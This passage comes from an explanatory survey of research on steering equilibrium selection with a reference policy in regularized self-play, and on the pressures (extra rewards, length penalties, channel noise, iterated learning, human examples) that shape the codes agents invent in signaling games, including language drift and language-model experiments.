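Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, then used the reference to choose an equilibrium. The main experiments covered Kuhn poker and four one-move games, whose equilibria are known exactly. Each equilibrium is identified by a single number between 0 and 1, such as the bluffing rate. Leal set the reference to a target equilibrium, trained the programs, and measured how far they ended from the target.

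The mean error was 0.002 when the reference stayed fixed and 0.007 when R-NaD kept resetting it. The results were also very close to exact equilibria. With resetting, exploitability (the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies) was typically about 0.00005.

The outcome depended on the reference, not on the policy the players started with. When Leal started the Kuhn players at a bluffing rate of 5% with a reference of 30%, they ended at 30.0%. When Leal swapped the two rates, they ended at 5.0%. Each result is an average of 20 runs.

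The effect also largely persisted under resetting, which soon replaces the designer's reference policy with the program's own. Even with the most frequent resets, a target of 3% led to a bluffing rate of 6.9%, and a target of 30% led to 31.8%. Every bluffing rate in the range is part of an equilibrium, so training put little pressure on the programs to change their rate.

Steering worked less well in three situations:

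- **The reference was not an equilibrium.** With a fixed reference of this kind in Kuhn poker, exploitability was between 0.08 and 0.25, which is more than the game's value of about 0.056 per hand. Weakening the penalty helped at first, but then training became unstable. Resetting the reference reduced exploitability, but the outcome could be hard to predict. A reference tilted toward cautious play led to a bluffing rate of 11.5%, although the nearest equilibrium had a rate of 2.9%.
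- **The target was near the edge of the range.** In the three-action game above, asking for a value of 0.32 for the first action produced about 0.19. The result was a genuine equilibrium, but not the requested one. This game accounts for about four fifths of the overall mean error of 0.007. Targets near an edge also caused most of the error in a sixth game, where two numbers describe each equilibrium.
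- **The learning steps were too large.** With the original settings, two games did not converge. In a third, the runs came close to equilibria but scattered widely among them, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. A single run could have landed near the target by luck. Smaller steps fixed all three games.

These games are a favorable case for steering. They are small enough to calculate every payoff exactly, and the neural networks that Leal tried in Kuhn poker had fewer than 800 parameters. More importantly, a player gets the same payoff at every equilibrium, so the reference only has to select among equally good options.

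In a stag hunt, payoffs can outweigh the reference. Suppose both players in the running example have a reference that hunts stag 60% of the time. All-stag is the equilibrium closer to the reference, with a divergence of 0.51 for each player, compared with 0.92 for all-hare. But hare has the higher expected payoff against a partner who hunts stag 60% of the time. With λ at 1, the players settle at hunting stag only 10% of the time, and they move to all-hare as the operator weakens the penalty. Gradually weakening the penalty leads to all-stag only if the reference hunts stag more than 75% of the time. The reference then works like a starting point, and its basin of attraction determines which equilibrium the players reach.

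### The analogy to language models

Developers often use the same kind of penalty when they fine-tune language models with human feedback. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), which studies the penalty in games with several players, says its purpose in fine-tuning is to keep the model close to a trusted reference. Leal suggests that the penalty also selects among policies that earn equal reward, but did not test this on language models.

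The closest evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. Among the many policies that solve a new task, this training favored ones close to the original model, because the model learns only from answers it already gives with some probability. Supervised training on fixed answers could reach equally good policies much farther away. The starting model can therefore act as a reference policy even if the designer does not specify one.

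However, each of these models learned alone on a fixed task. In Diplomacy, where the other players were also learning, starting an agent from human play was not enough to keep it close to human play.

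## Pressures on languages that agents invent

Programs that need to share information can invent a code, as the Hanabi players did with their hints. Researchers call this emergent communication and usually study it with a signaling game, which Lewis introduced in *Convention*. A speaker sees an object and sends a symbol. A listener sees only the symbol and guesses which object the speaker saw. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

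### Six equally good codes

Suppose there are three equally common objects and three symbols, a, b and c. The speaker can give each object its own symbol in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and each of these codes works every time if the listener reads it correctly. All six earn the same reward, so chance events early in training determine which one a pair learns. A speaker from one training run and a listener from another succeed one time in three on average, which is no better than guessing.

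The game also has poor equilibria. If the speaker picks symbols at random, the listener has no reason to use them, and if the listener ignores them, the speaker has no reason to choose them carefully. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In a less extreme case, the speaker sends *a* for the first two objects and *b* for the third, and the listener answers "first object" to *a* and "third object" to *b* or *c*. They succeed two times in three. The speaker cannot improve on this alone because the listener never chooses the second object, whatever symbol it receives. The listener cannot either, because it receives *a* for both the first and second objects.

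### Rewards for speaking and listening

Babbling can persist even if the speaker's symbols carry a little information. Suppose the first of three objects appears half the time and the other two appear a quarter of the time each. A listener that ignores the symbols does best by always choosing the first object. If the speaker sends the symbol b 40% of the time for the second object and 30% of the time for the others, the first object is still the most likely one after a b. The listener should change its answer only if b is more than twice as likely after the second object as after the first. Until then, making b more informative doesn't increase the speaker's reward.

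Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a small extra reward for each agent. The speaker's reward depends on

H(message) − H(message | what the speaker sees),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The difference is large if the speaker uses many symbols overall but uses them consistently. In the game with three equally common objects, it is 1.58 bits for each of the six good codes and zero for babbling, so the reward favors communication without favoring a particular code. In practice, Eccles and colleagues had the speaker keep some randomness, because maximizing the difference directly led to poor solutions. The listener's reward depends on how much its choices change when it receives the messages.

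They tested these rewards in two games. In the first, each agent sees a handwritten digit and the listener must give the sum. In the second, one agent can easily find a treasure but cannot reach it, while the other can reach it but has trouble finding it. The table shows how many of 50 runs learned to communicate usefully:

| Extra reward | Adding digits | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
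| For attentive listening | 88% | 64% |
| For informative speaking | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Each reward helps the other agent learn. Once the listener reacts to symbols, even badly, the speaker's choice of symbols can affect its own reward. The listener gains by using the symbols once they carry information. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not produce communication in any of the 50 runs of the digit task. A speaker can influence a listener without linking its symbols to what it sees.

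Many codes were still far from optimal. In a typical treasure hunt, the first agent reported only on the rightmost of four tunnels and left its partner to search the others.

### A cost on long messages

Agents that can vary the length of their messages may settle on a wasteful code. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents to communicate about 1,000 items whose frequencies were as uneven as those of words. The most common item came up 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest. Common words tend to be short in human languages, but the agents gave the most common items the longest messages.

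When agents had 40 symbols to choose from and could use up to 30 per message, their messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each item came up. By the same measure, common English words average 3.7 and the most efficient code possible averages 2.3. Untrained speakers did not favor long messages, but untrained listeners' responses differed more across the agents' long messages than across shorter ones. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and speakers faced no penalty for sending them.

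Chaabouni and colleagues then subtracted a small amount from the reward for each symbol. Suppose one item comes up 90% of the time and another 10%, and the two available messages are one and four symbols long. The average message is 1.3 symbols long if the common item gets the short message and 3.7 if it gets the long one. Both codes always succeed, so any penalty per symbol, however small, gives the first code a higher reward.

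In the experiment, the penalty reduced the average message length to 7.2 and gave common items shorter messages. It also slowed learning and made more runs fail, and when it was too high, pairs could not learn to communicate. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that later simulations also produced shorter messages for common items by imitating how people produce and understand speech.

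### Noise in the channel

A code can describe an object's features separately or give each object an unrelated message. Linguists call the first property compositionality. These two codes describe the same four objects:

| Object | Compositional code | Irregular code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | aa | aa |
| Red circle | ba | bb |
| Green square | ab | ab |
| Green circle | bb | ba |

In the compositional code, the first letter gives the shape and the second gives the color. Both codes work perfectly if every message arrives intact. If each letter has a 10% chance of changing into the other letter of the alphabet, a listener using the compositional code gets an average of 0.20 features wrong per message, because each wrong letter affects only one feature. With the irregular code, the average rises to 0.28 because one wrong letter can affect both features. For example, changing the first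 letter of aa turns a red square into a green circle.

This advantage depends on partial credit. If the agents earned a reward only when both features were right, both codes would fail 19% of the time. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) proved that, under idealized conditions, noise combined with partial credit makes compositional codes the best.

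They then trained neural networks to describe pictures of objects with four shapes and four colors, using messages of two symbols. They scored each code by how closely differences between messages matched differences between objects. A perfectly compositional code scores 1 and a random one at most about 0.2. The results are averages over 100 runs:

| Noise per symbol | Compositionality score | Accuracy |
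|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 89% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 59% |

Moderate noise therefore made the codes more compositional but reduced accuracy, and the codes were already fairly compositional without it. How the agents earned partial credit mattered more. When Kuciński and colleagues replaced shape and color with two arbitrary features, each a mixture of both, the codes became compositional in those features instead. Noise leads agents to the categories people use only if the reward already reflects them.

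### Replacing the listener or the whole generation

A speaker that keeps getting new listeners is under pressure to use a code that is easy to learn. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) trained speakers to describe 32 objects to a listener, and replaced the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps. After 50 listeners, the average compositionality score was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for speakers that kept the same listener throughout. New listeners also learned codes faster from speakers whose listeners had been replaced. Both groups of speakers succeeded about 97% of the time, so the replacements changed the code without improving communication between partners.

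Replacing all ten listeners together raised the score to 0.59, while replacing them one at a time left it at about 0.56. When a speaker's only listener is replaced, success falls to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The speaker then has little to lose by exploring, and may find a code that the newcomer learns faster. If nine experienced listeners remain, success falls only to about 82%, and the speaker mostly keeps its code. Replacements also had no detectable effect when the researchers halved the speaker's bonus for exploring.

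Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, replaced speakers as well, a method known as iterated learning. Each generation works as follows:

1. An untrained speaker briefly learns from messages that the previous speaker produced.
2. An untrained listener learns from the new speaker.
3. The two play the game together, which removes ambiguous messages.
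4. The speaker produces messages for the next generation.

Compositional codes are extremely rare. With 64 objects, 64 messages and two features, only about 3.3 billion of the roughly 10⁸⁹ unambiguous codes are compositional. But networks learn regular patterns faster than exceptions, so a new speaker that stops learning early has picked up more of the regularities, and its code is more regular than the one it learned from.

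The length of this first step affected how compositional the language was after 80 generations. The compositionality score was about 0.94 when speakers had 2,000 rounds of imitation. It was only 0.20 with 100 rounds, because speakers learned almost nothing from their predecessors, and 0.84 with 8,000, because they copied more of the irregularities.

A compositional code should also let agents describe objects they have never encountered. Ren and colleagues tested this by leaving some of the 64 objects out of training:

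| Agents replaced each generation | Success with 8 unseen objects | Success with 32 unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 10% |
| Listener only | 9% | 12% |
| Speaker only | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 56% |

Replacing only the listener did little to improve performance on unseen objects, which fits the small gain Li and Bowling found. Most of the benefit came from making new speakers relearn the code.

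How easy a language is to learn depends on the learner. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents communicated about numbers of objects. Compositional codes became dominant over the generations when the numbers were presented as images or in a second format, but did not develop with a third.

### Human examples before self-play

A designer who wants agents to use an existing language can combine human examples with self-play. Suppose the target language in the three-object game calls the first object b. An agent that learns this before self-play has only two good codes left, and a second example would leave only one. If self-play comes first, the agents may already use a for the first object and b for the second. Teaching them to call the first object b would then give two objects the same symbol.

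Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, found the same problem in a game with ten objects and ten words. Agents that started with human-style examples for some of the words used self-play to fill in the rest sensibly. Agents that started with self-play later corrected their words for the objects in the examples, but ended up with several words for the same object. In a larger game, the researchers started agents with invented languages that had exactly the same structure as the target language. These agents still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as agents that had started with examples.

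In one game, a listener had to pick the right photograph out of ten. Agents that started with English captions and then switched permanently to self-play did much worse with English than agents that alternated between the two. Each period of self-play usually made the alternating agents' English worse, but the next period with captions more than made up for it.

### Drift away from human language

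English can change during self-play because it has many more possible messages than a task needs. Suppose the three-object game has a fourth symbol, d, and the listener happens to read both a and d as the first object. The speaker can then switch from a to d, which changes the pair's code without reducing either agent's reward. After that, the listener no longer gets practice with a and may start to read it differently.

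Researchers use the term "language drift" when agents' language moves away from human usage. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, list examples from earlier experiments. Agents shortened "is it a cat?" to "is cat?", and used "an old teaching" to mean "an old man". Such agents may understand each other perfectly but communicate poorly with people.

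Their remedy, seeded iterated learning, begins with an agent trained on human language. A copy of the agent, called the teacher, practices the task for a short time. The original agent, called the student, then briefly imitates the teacher's messages, and the cycle repeats with a new copy. As in Ren and colleagues' method, brief imitation passes on regular patterns more readily than peculiar ones. But the student keeps what it already knows, so the method preserves a language instead of creating one. In a signaling game with 3,125 objects, it did better than ordinary self-play and self-play mixed with examples, both at the task and at keeping the original language.

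A translation game provided a harder test. One agent translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. They earn a reward only for good German, so nothing in the reward requires the English in the middle to stay English. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, compared four ways of training these agents:

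| Training | What happened to the English |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | It collapsed while the German improved |
| Task reward mixed with human examples | It held up at first, then suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps |
| Seeded iterated learning | It did not collapse, but the agent gave human translations a lower probability |
| Seeded iterated learning, with human examples for the teacher | It did not collapse, and it matched human translations best |

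Human examples can fail to prevent drift even when they are used throughout training. Giving them more weight only delayed the collapse and made the German worse. At the time of the collapse, the examples and the task reward began to push the agent in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect that this conflict caused the collapse, since the examples came from general text while the task used picture captions, but they did not establish how it would do so.

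### Which pressures can end

In the three-object game, any of the six good codes should last after the pressure that produced it ends, because an agent that changes its code when its partner doesn't loses reward. The rewards for speaking and listening are therefore the best ones to remove during training. They only need to get the agents out of babbling, and after that the listener's reward could do harm by encouraging it to react to useless messages. Eccles and colleagues kept both rewards on throughout training, so the prediction that a code would last without them is untested.

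Protection against drift has to continue in some form. Lowe and colleagues' agents lost some of their English when the captions stopped. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing what happens when an intervention is removed. Seeded iterated learning can work without human examples after the start, but only because the agents keep imitating.

Theory gives no clear answer for the other pressures. A short code remains an equilibrium without a penalty on length, but listeners can still tell long messages apart more easily, and speakers could gradually lengthen their messages without losing reward. Chaabouni and colleagues did not report testing what happens when the penalty is removed and training continues.

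Kuciński and colleagues varied the noise during training. Starting without noise and raising it to 15% after 2,700 updates gave a compositionality score of 0.90, compared with 0.85 when the noise began after 200 updates, so noise does not have to be present from the beginning. Lowering it from 15% to 10% partway through made almost no difference. They never lowered it to zero, so they did not test whether its effect lasts after it is removed.

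Li and Bowling also did not continue training after stopping the replacements. When their speakers kept one listener, the speakers' codes became less compositional as training went on, even though communication remained successful. A code that new listeners had made more regular might lose that regularity in the same way once the replacements stopped.

### Codes among language models

More recent experiments replace the small networks with large language models. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), models learned an artificial vocabulary with no internal structure and used it in a signaling game. The vocabulary became more regular as they played. Passing it from one generation of agents to the next made it easier to learn, but also strengthened features that human languages lack.

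This supports Ren and colleagues' account of how repeated learning amplifies a weak preference, but it shows that the result need not resemble human language. The preferences come from the model, much as a slight bias in Llama 3.1's responses led whole populations to settle on the letter M. An operator who replaces agents to get a more understandable code may therefore get one that is mainly easier for other copies of the model.

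*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) extends this kind of experiment to 45 human participants. People and models learn made-up words such as "watopo" for some of the 27 combinations of shape, color and number, then use them to communicate. At the end, the people label all 27, including 12 they have not seen. The people learn the words by studying examples, while the model receives the list of words and meanings in its prompt. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) also leaves the models' weights fixed and adjusts their prompts.

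When a model's weights are fixed, its code exists only in its prompt, as in the populations that chose between Q and M. A removal test must therefore remove the pressure without erasing the agents' memory. If an operator used an instruction such as "keep messages short" to shape a code, the test would be to delete the instruction, keep the record of earlier messages, and see whether new messages stay short.
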